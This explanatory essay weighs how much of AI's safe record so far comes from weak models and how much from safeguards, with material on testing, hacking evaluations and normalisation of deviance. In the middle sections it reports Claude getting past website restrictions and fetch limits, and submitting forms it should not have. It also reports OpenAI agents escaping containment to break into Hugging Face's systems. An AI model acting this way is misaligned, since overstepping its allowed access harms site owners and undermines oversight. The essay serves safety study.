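- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it that powerful.
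- **Alignment:** AI becomes that powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

A technical plateau is a case of low hazard, since nobody has to do anything about the danger. A ban and oversight are both forms of mitigation. Alignment counts as low hazard if powerful systems turn out to be harmless without special effort, and as mitigation if they are harmless because engineers worked to make them so. The philosophers also mention a case of luck, in which powerful systems keep trying to destroy humanity and happen to fail each time. They think such luck would not last over the thousands of years they consider.

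They treat the four routes as successive layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed, which they take to include a lasting loss of human autonomy, only if all four fail. The overall risk is therefore the product of the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is 0.01 per cent, and if each has a 10 per cent chance, it is 66 per cent. Because the chances multiply, people who disagree modestly about each layer can disagree greatly about the total risk.

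One of their examples shows why it matters whether alignment counts as low hazard or as mitigation. An optimist about alignment gives the four routes chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent, in the order listed. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. If alignment comes without effort, the intrinsic hazard is 45 per cent, and bans and oversight prevent 52 per cent of it. If alignment takes work, the intrinsic hazard is 90 per cent, and mitigation prevents 76 per cent of it. The residual risk is the same either way, but stopping alignment work would leave it unchanged in the first case and double it to 43 per cent in the second.

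Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles on every route to survival. They doubt that the science will stall, given how fast AI has improved. A ban would require rival countries and companies to give up large rewards together. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources even without being hostile to them. Oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, and small risks add up over time. If the risk of a fatal failure is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is 63 per cent. Successful oversight may also encourage developers to build more powerful systems, which are harder to control.

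"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk of destruction is at least 5 per cent. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the plateaus will hold must be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would otherwise succeed to put the risk below 5 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are judgements. A sceptic who is 99 per cent sure of a technical plateau would put the risk at no more than 1 per cent, but that estimate relies almost entirely on low hazard, which the sceptic has to defend with evidence about AI itself.

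The philosophers think accidents are one of the likelier ways to bring about a ban, which puts two kinds of mitigation in conflict. They imagine that in 2030 a safeguard stops an AI system that would otherwise have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does certain harm and may not lead to a ban. They suggest that a near miss might be enough to persuade governments. For that to work, the people who ran the safeguard would have to disclose what it had stopped, and others would have to believe that the city had been in danger.

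## Is AI's own record so far owed to weak models or to safeguards?

Chatbots and AI agents have been in wide use for several years without causing a catastrophe. This record is as ambiguous as that of older technologies, though some people count it as further evidence that AI is safe. The models may have been too weak to do great harm, safeguards may have held them back, or we may have been lucky. Unlike historians of the Cold War, AI researchers can switch off many of the safeguards and see what a model does without them.

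### Testing a model with its safeguards off

A company that releases a powerful model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests, adds separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers, and monitors accounts for misuse. It can disable much of this protection and have its own staff or government testers measure what the model can do. In the formula r = h(1 − m), this brings m close to zero, so r is close to h. A hospital could not ethically withhold treatment from its asthma patients to make the same measurement. The experts in the Delphi survey had to guess how much mitigation would reduce risk, whereas testers can compare the same model with and without these safeguards.

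Testing a model on a network that nobody is guarding overstates the model's intrinsic hazard, because the test leaves out security staff who should count as part of the baseline. Measures are classified by their purpose, and companies employ these staff to stop human hackers, which they would do even without AI.

Testers also supply the motive for an attack. A real attack needs someone who wants to carry it out, and a test cannot show how many people do. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

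Small tests can also understate the danger. A dozen runs will probably miss a fault that appears once in a million conversations, and they don't show what happens when thousands of people misuse a model at once.

Safeguards against misalignment are harder to remove. A developer can turn off a classifier but not the training that shaped a model's goals, because the effects of that training are part of the model. Tests with safeguards off are therefore better at measuring what a criminal could do with a model than what the model might do on its own.

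### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but declined to release the full version. News outlets reported that the company thought it too dangerous to release. People now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm because its writing looks clumsy compared with that of current chatbots.

OpenAI claimed less than the headlines did. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment in responsible disclosure. The company was worried about fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam, none of which would end civilisation. It published a much smaller model straight away, and in May it adopted what it called a staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version was 8 per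 cent of the full model's size and the next about a quarter, while selected research institutions studied the full model. OpenAI released the full model that November.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the company reported partway through the experiment that it had found no malicious use of the versions already released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Research by its partners had found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed. But after November anyone could use the full model, and the feared flood of fake articles did not follow.

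GPT-2's low hazard explains its safety record better than the staged release does, since the release delayed general access by only nine months. The precaution was temporary, imposed little burden, and was reasonable given what OpenAI knew. The alarm was false for GPT-2, but people have since used stronger models for all the purposes that worried OpenAI in 2019.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

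A randomised trial provides better evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

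Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain why so few people succeeded. Laboratory work was hard to learn this way. The models often got genetic sequences wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A practical obstacle kept the hazard low without anyone having to enforce it, as the difficulty of making plutonium did.

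The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, though. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result was therefore about 64 per cent likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95 per cent likely if it had no effect, so the null result favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by only 1.5 to 1.

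Some of the detailed results also suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent in the other group, and people with AI generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6, which makes very large effects unlikely.

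The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. As of December 2026, all of these are more than a year old. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models, tools and users' skills all improve. They also did not test trained biologists, who are better able to notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. The trial therefore supports low hazard only for novices using the models of mid-2025.

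### Breaking into a guarded network

The evidence on hacking has changed much faster. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April a model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

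Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, without human help, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), all three models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so safeguards can't explain why the older model failed. It failed because it was less capable, and the newer ones succeeded because they were more capable and therefore more hazardous. This evidence separates the effect of the hazard from that of the precautions unusually well, since the two tended to change together with past technologies.

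The test conditions still favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version also has its safeguards on. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any challenges at the top level.

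OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

The share of these requests that gets through has therefore fallen almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. If we treat the refusal rate as a rough stand-in for m, the residual risk has fallen only if the hazard grew less than about fivefold between the two models. Nobody has measured the hazard on a scale that would settle this. But a model that always succeeds at something its predecessor never managed could easily be more than five times as dangerous in the wrong hands, so better safeguards may not have made the public any safer.

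### The attacks that criminals actually make

Real attackers mostly use cheaper tools. On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers combine automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

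The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had attributed the growing risk to flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

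This is good evidence that defences make a difference, though most of these defences existed before the danger did. Organisations install updates and protect passwords because of human hackers, so by the purpose rule these habits belong to the baseline. AI companies' safeguards do much less here, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove its safeguards, and the company that made it cannot see how they use it.

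The NCSC can also judge only the attacks it knows about. The current tools leave plenty of traces for defenders to notice, but the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier. Its evidence would not include an attack that no victim noticed, and good practice might not stop that kind of attack.

Zero Energy is a reason to doubt that the finding will stay true for long. Constantin reports that the network followed many best practices for cyber defence and that the NCSC had reviewed its design, but the two Astra models still got in. A security team might have caught them, so the test does not contradict what the NCSC said about this autumn's attacks. It does mean that a company with good defences but no one monitoring its network should not assume it is safe from an equally strong model that lacks safeguards. The NCSC seems to agree. On the day the institute published its results, the agency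 warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the calculation for all organisations.

For now, the strongest models are mostly behind their developers' safeguards, and criminals use weaker ones. Mitigation therefore explains more of AI's record on hacking than it did a year ago. If open models reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, those safeguards won't protect anyone from them, and keeping the record good will depend even more on other kinds of mitigation.

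### Unintended actions on real websites

Models can also cause harm that no user intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case involving its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies.

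Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and that it notified every agency involved. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Safeguards don't deserve much credit for the small impact, because Claude got past a restriction in several of these cases. The actions themselves were minor, but a more capable model willing to work around a barrier on a more dangerous task could have done much more damage. The ban on live access came afterwards and is a good example of adaptive mitigation, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect most AI safety to work.

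It works only for failures that somebody notices, and only if people don't get used to them. The remedy stops Claude from submitting forms on real websites during these evaluations, but it also means Anthropic learns less about how Claude behaves on the real internet. Developers will face this trade-off more often as models improve, because the most realistic tests of a dangerous model are also the most likely to do harm.

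### Why old results expire

A molecule of CFC-11 can destroy as much ozone today as it could in 1930, so old evidence about it is still useful. Old evidence about AI is less useful because "AI" refers to a series of different systems, and each new one can do things the last one could not. Low hazard is a good explanation for GPT-2's record and a fairly good one for novices doing biology in 2025, but it is already out of date for hacking. None of these tests shows that any model so far could cause a catastrophe that meets Bostrom's threshold, even with every safeguard off, so low hazard may still be enough to explain why AI has not ended civilisation.

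A harmless record so far is little comfort about the next model. In an invented example, one forecaster thinks every generation of models carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, while another thinks the first generation carried 0.1 per cent and that the risk triples each time. The first gives civilisation a 99.6 per cent chance of surviving four generations and the second gives it 96 per cent, so four harmless generations would hardly show which of them is right. But they disagree far more about the fifth generation, for which the first puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and the second at 8.1 per cent.

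The assessment of even an old model can change, because someone may connect the model to better software or learn to use it more skilfully. Hong and colleagues mention both possibilities for biology.

Testing each new model with its safeguards off is a much better guide to how dangerous it could be than counting the past generations that did no harm, provided the tests stay hard enough. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected models to take much longer to beat it. Two models have now beaten it on every completed run, so it can't measure how much more capable the next one is.

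## When does past survival undermine itself as an argument against precaution?

Developers can test a model only after they have built it. To make decisions about models that don't exist yet, people rely on history, and many conclude from it that AI needs no special precautions. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that society should handle AI as it handled every important earlier technology, through evolving rules and practices. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, calling the dozens of norms for responsible AI unnecessary at best and warning that they would stifle economies if they became law.

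Step by step, the argument from past survival runs:

1. People feared earlier technologies.
2. None of those technologies ended civilisation.
3. AI is relevantly similar to them.
4. So AI needs no special precautions.

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the argument that people once worried about coffee, coffee proved safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. The first premise is true but adds little, since people have feared both harmless and dangerous things. Alexander looked for a sound principle behind the argument and considered "most technologies don't go wrong", but people make the same argument with failed predictions of overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies.

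The second premise is also true, and *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* builds a forecast on it. It argues that because humans have never gone extinct, the base rate of extinction is zero, and any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Taken literally, this would be a mistake, because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. A forecaster can sensibly start from a low number, but has to say how low and why.

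The main difficulty is with the third premise, which doesn't specify how AI is similar to past technologies. Those technologies came with treaties, inspectors and drug regulators. If these precautions explain why civilisation survived, AI would be in the same position only if it had precautions too, so the record supports taking them. If civilisation survived because the hazard was low, AI may need no precautions, but showing this takes evidence beyond survival, which was equally likely under either explanation. If civilisation survived by luck, the record gives no reason to relax.

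Past survival undermines itself as an argument against precaution when we survived because of precautions, since anyone who acts on the argument removes what kept us safe. If we survived because the hazard was low, the argument does not have this problem, but it needs proof of the low hazard from chemistry, biology or engineering. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed before a Canadian parliamentary committee that many past warnings were wrong, but said that nuclear weapons really were catastrophic and that we treat them very differently from the internet.

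### The umbrella in the rainstorm

The dilemma also arises in law. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required American states and counties with the worst records of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. By 2013 far more black citizens were registering and voting in those places. In *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that determined which places needed approval. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2013) wrote in dissent that dropping the requirement while it still worked was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

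Ginsburg also described a trap for any law that comes up for renewal. If the law works, there is less evidence of discrimination, and opponents can argue that nobody needs it any more. If it fails, there is plenty of evidence of discrimination, but little reason to renew it.

Her comparison assumes that it is raining, and she gave separate evidence for that. Between 1982 and 2006 the Justice Department blocked more than 700 proposed changes that it judged discriminatory, and local authorities altered or withdrew over 800 others. In 2001, for instance, the mayor and the all-white board of aldermen of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled the town's election after an unprecedented number of black candidates came forward. The department made them hold it, and the town elected its first black mayor.

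She also pointed out that the places that needed approval had less than a quarter of the country's population but 56 per cent of the successful lawsuits under another part of the Act, which applied everywhere. Relative to population, they had nearly four times as many as the rest of the country, even with the extra protection in force.

This record is much better evidence than an absence of harm, because it consists of harms that officials attempted and somebody stopped. The umbrella comparison shows that staying dry is a bad reason to throw the umbrella away, but it can't show that anyone needed an umbrella in the first place. Without a record of stopped harms, it would persuade only people who already believed in the danger. That is roughly the position with AI catastrophe, where people disagree about whether the danger is real.

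### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction can change the events it is about. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialists spread this prediction, workers formed unions partly in response, and the unions slowed or stopped the trend. People now call a prediction like this a self-defeating prophecy.

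Successful preparation can make a danger look unreal, which is known as the preparedness paradox. It can also lead people to increase the danger. When a levee keeps a floodplain dry for decades, people start to think the land is safe and build houses on it. The next flood that overtops the levee then does far more damage.

In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*, the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". He asks how much credit the captain of the *Titanic* would have received for missing the iceberg. A critic of Tabarrok's work illustrated this by calling the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer exaggerated, since the disaster never came. Tabarrok replied that the Montreal Protocol was one of the reasons it never came, and the world-avoided models support this.

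Tabarrok thinks this gives politicians a reason to wait for emergencies and then respond, because voters can see a response. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 found that the country's planning before the pandemic had concentrated on coping with a disease rather than stopping its spread. The passage comes from Marginal Revolution's paper *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), which recommends measures that can work despite short-sighted voters, such as testing sewage for viruses, rather than relying on better leaders to solve the problem. Sewage tests would also let people see an outbreak that officials then contained.

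### A forecast that changes the risk

A small model with invented figures shows how far apart a warning and its outcome can end up. Let h be the intrinsic hazard, p the risk that people believe in, and e the share of the hazard that their efforts prevent:

risk = h(1 − e), where e = k × p, up to a maximum of 1

Here k measures how strongly people react to a forecast. Suppose the hazard is 20 per cent and k is 10, so people prevent another tenth of the hazard for each percentage point of risk they expect.

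| Forecast that people believe | Share of hazard prevented | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 6.7% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% |

If everyone believes a forecast of 0 per cent, nobody makes any effort and the risk is 20 per cent, but if everyone believes a forecast of 20 per cent, they prevent the whole hazard. The only forecast that is still correct after people react to it is about 6.7 per cent. This is the solution to p = h(1 − kp), which is p = h/(1 + hk). Here p is the forecast, h is the 20 per cent risk without any effort, and kp is the share of the hazard that people prevent, with k = 10.

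If a technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a forecaster who puts the risk at zero misses the danger entirely but will still look right four times out of five. In those cases, a forecaster who correctly said 20 per cent has to explain why nothing happened.

The self-consistent forecast is also a poor guide to the hazard. With the same k, a hazard of 1 per cent leads to a risk of about 0.9 per cent, and a hazard of 100 per cent leads to a risk of about 9 per cent. A hundredfold increase in the hazard therefore raises the risk people face only about tenfold.

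People may never settle on the self-consistent forecast either. Suppose they base each year's effort on the previous year's risk, starting from a forecast of 5 per cent. The risk goes to 10 per cent, then zero, then 20 per cent, and keeps alternating between zero and 20, because people make no effort after a safe year and the maximum effort after a dangerous one. If they react less sharply, with k at 4, the swings die down and the risk settles at about 11 per cent. Real people see only whether a disaster happened, so they can neglect a danger for much longer than one year.

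Forecasters can avoid most of this trouble by giving two conditional estimates, such as 20 per cent if nobody acts and zero with full effort. Both remain true however people respond. The Delphi survey of AI experts similarly collected one set of estimates with extra mitigation and one without.

In the model, people respond to a warning by taking care. But a government that hears how powerful AI could become may decide to build it before its rivals do. In that case k is negative for that government, and the warning raises the risk.

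### Replies that do not depend on survival alone

Someone who accepts the dilemma can still oppose precautions. ITIF's position suggests one argument for doing so, that people contained earlier dangers by learning from experience and can therefore drop the measures they take in advance. Cars fit this account well. But the restrictions on gene splicing and the first bans on CFC sprays came before anyone had observed the harm, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole record. Adaptation also can't protect against a first accident that nobody survives.

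Adaptive and anticipatory measures are also harder to separate than this reply assumes. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and Congress responded the following year by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. A generation later, that law protected Americans from thalidomide, which nobody had thought of in 1938. People who want to learn from experience with AI may still favour broad rules that require evidence of safety in advance, because experience with medicines supports such rules.

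A better reply is that tests of some past technologies, such as gene splicing and embedded chips, showed low hazard independently of survival. In these cases the argument against precaution doesn't undermine itself. It also doesn't need civilisation's survival as a premise, because the tests would have been just as convincing a day after the technology appeared.

A company can make the same kind of case for a particular AI model by testing it with its safeguards off, though not for the model's successor.

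The remaining reply is that precautions have costs. CSIS stresses this when it warns that bad rules would hurt the less well-off more than elites. This objection can be sound even if the danger is real. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and precautions that prevent 90 per cent of the hazard cost $100 billion. If the hazard is 1 per cent, the precautions lower the risk by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth $90 billion on average, less than they cost. If it is 10 per cent, they lower the risk by 9 points, worth $900 billion. Someone choosing between these two estimates would have to be almost 99 per cent confident in the lower one before rejecting the precautions.

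If the same precautions cost $500 billion, someone who thinks the two explanations equally likely should reject them, because they are worth only $495 billion on average. So an opponent of an expensive measure may not need to prove that AI is harmless. This calculation leaves out anything without a price, such as the end of humanity, and cheaper measures that would do nearly as much good.

### Crediting precautions for every quiet year

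People who favour precautions can make the opposite mistake of treating a clean record as enough to show that the precautions worked. In the voting case, Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, objected that the defence of the law would put it beyond scrutiny, because the law's supporters could always say that it had deterred a county from discriminating, however clean the county's record became. Ginsburg had evidence that answered him, but his objection is right against anyone who argues from a clean record alone.

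The same thing can happen with AI. If nothing goes wrong, an advocate of strict rules can say the rules worked. If something does go wrong, the advocate can say they were too weak, so no outcome would count as evidence against the danger or the rules.

Under probability theory, a quiet year and a disaster can't both raise a person's confidence that a danger is real. Their confidence before the year begins has to equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Somebody who is 50 per cent confident can't expect to rise to 55 per cent after a quiet year and to 90 per cent after a disaster. If a disaster would raise their confidence, a quiet year has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly. If they think precautions have made the dangerous technology exactly as safe as a harmless one, neither result should change their confidence. A quiet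 year should raise it only if they think precautions have made the dangerous technology safer than the harmless one, which few people believe.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of this kind of mistake. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone. Mechanize complains that they rely on parables and analogies and offer no theory that data could refute. The complaint is partly fair, because nobody can test a prediction of extinction by waiting for it. But the prediction depends on intermediate claims, such as that training will produce systems with goals their developers did not intend, or that some systems will hide those goals from testers. Researchers can look for both in existing models, and failing to find them in capable models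 should make the prediction less credible.

So a defender of precaution also needs more than an uneventful record. They should explain how the harm would come about, support that explanation with tests, measurements or comparisons, and show that the precaution acts on that mechanism. A count of what the precaution has stopped can help, but a million refused chatbot requests are weak evidence if most came from curious students. Defenders should also say in advance what result would persuade them to relax the precaution.

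The Voting Rights Act met this last condition quite well. Congress gave the approval requirement an expiry date and had to gather new evidence for each renewal. Nearly 200 local jurisdictions won exemptions, partly by obeying the Act for ten years. An AI rule could work similarly, lapsing unless legislators renew it and exempting types of model that prove harmless when tested without safeguards. Legislators should be more careful about exempting a developer after ten years without incident, because a county's officials have much the same powers in year eleven as before, while the developer may by then be releasing far more capable models.

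If neither side has good evidence, the biologists' reasoning from 1975 applies again: governments can repeal an unnecessary rule, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. That favours precautions that are temporary and easy to bear, even when the danger is doubtful, but not every proposed precaution.

### How safe flights wore down safety at NASA

A run of successes can also weaken precautions that everybody involved considers necessary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process at NASA and called it the normalisation of deviance. An organisation breaks its own safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions people treat the breach as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are susceptible to the same process.

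Vaughan's case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers had found that hot gas eroded the rings on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters warned that the rings could fail in freezing weather. By then NASA had shifted the burden of proof from the people who wanted to launch to the engineers, who couldn't prove that launching was unsafe.

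The space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate it, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79 per cent. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', and the damage to O-rings on earlier flights was evidence for the higher risk.

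Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That claim is too strong, since 24 safe flights are some evidence, and a thousand would have been much more. NASA's error was to give a small amount of evidence far too much weight and to count flights with damaged seals as successes.

False assurance of this kind is one of four mechanisms they describe. The others are pressure to deliver on time, organisational divisions that keep warnings from the people who decide, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. All of these are easier to ignore while nothing goes wrong. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which trusted the company after decades of mostly successful work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software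 relying on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Barkett and colleagues see similar conditions in AI. The leading companies write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests, and each model they release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a healthy safety culture, people would treat an incident like this as a warning, like a damaged ring, rather than count it as a success because the harm was limited.

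The paper acknowledges that none of this proves AI companies are drifting. It uses three historical cases that investigators had documented thoroughly, as they do after disasters. Organisations that cut the same corners without a disaster never had a commission of inquiry. The cases can therefore show how drift leads to disaster, but not how often. Their bias is the opposite of that in LeCun's list of past scares, which leaves out the warnings that came true. AI also differs from these cases because its failures are harder to inspect than a rubber ring, and because AI companies discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

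A company that loosens its safety policy may be drifting, or it may have learned that an old rule was pointless. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by checking which events the policy changes follow. Companies are probably learning if they mostly revise their policies after new safety findings, and probably drifting if they loosen them after a rival releases a better model. Researchers could run this test now because the policies are public. In the meantime, the paper recommends that companies treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and collect fresh evidence of safety for each more capable generation.

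### Can safety work make a later failure worse?

Philosophers have also argued that some precautions are dangerous because they succeed. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because falling from much higher could kill her, while falling now might only break a few bones.

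Cappelen and his co-authors then apply the reasoning to AI. Suppose we are sure that AI will eventually cause a serious failure, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the failure to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. If we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, we shouldn't take those measures. They find this conclusion implausible too, and offer the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

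An optimist can argue that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. The paper replies that people and equipment are fallible, and that near-perfect control requires great precision, unlike doing damage. Using AI to improve safety would help, but new abilities would still outrun the safeguards at times.

Another response is to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. The philosophers expect this to face the same obstacles, but they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea even if she climbed higher because of them. The handles would make a fall less likely and give her something to grab if she fell. Plenty of AI safety work, such as the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, is more like the handles than the chalk.

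Readers on the forum LessWrong were divided over Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety*. One reader admitted that their own proposals for aligning AI were open to the criticism. Another asked whether Cappelen and colleagues were assuming their conclusion by taking failure as certain.

That assumption matters a lot. Suppose the first failure would kill 20,000 people without a safety measure and 2 million with it. The measure still saves lives on average if it brings the chance of any failure below 1 per cent, which is hard to do. If the early failure would already kill a million, the measure only has to bring the chance below 50 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest when early failures are small, later ones are enormous and safety work only postpones failure.

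The argument also depends on the early failure changing what people do. If developers recover from a small disaster and carry on, the large one may follow anyway, and withholding the safety measure will have added 20,000 deaths to the total. The later paper on survival stories suggests that an accident might lead to a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that anyone can count on this. Companies could explain a small accident away as a fault they have now fixed, and a system that behaved well until it was powerful might cause no small accidents at all. Preventing minor accidents also teaches engineers how to prevent major ones. Sterri and Skjelbred also think it would probably be wrong to let people come to harm for the sake of a ban that might never happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing or allowing accidents, only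 working hard to get good policy out of those that occur.

Another LessWrong reader objected that the central proposal of people like Yudkowsky is to pause or halt AI development, which is nothing like chalk because it keeps the climber from going any higher. The 2024 paper is compatible with such a proposal, and mentions bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible consequences. It does not support building more powerful AI without precautions, since it starts from the premise that AI is extremely dangerous.

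Reports of near misses can provide some of the warning that an accident provides, with less harm. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes that ended harmlessly to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects their identities. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous, no-fault system for AI. If AI companies' staff used it, outsiders could learn how often a single safeguard was all that prevented a model from causing serious harm, which they could never learn from a record of years without accidents.
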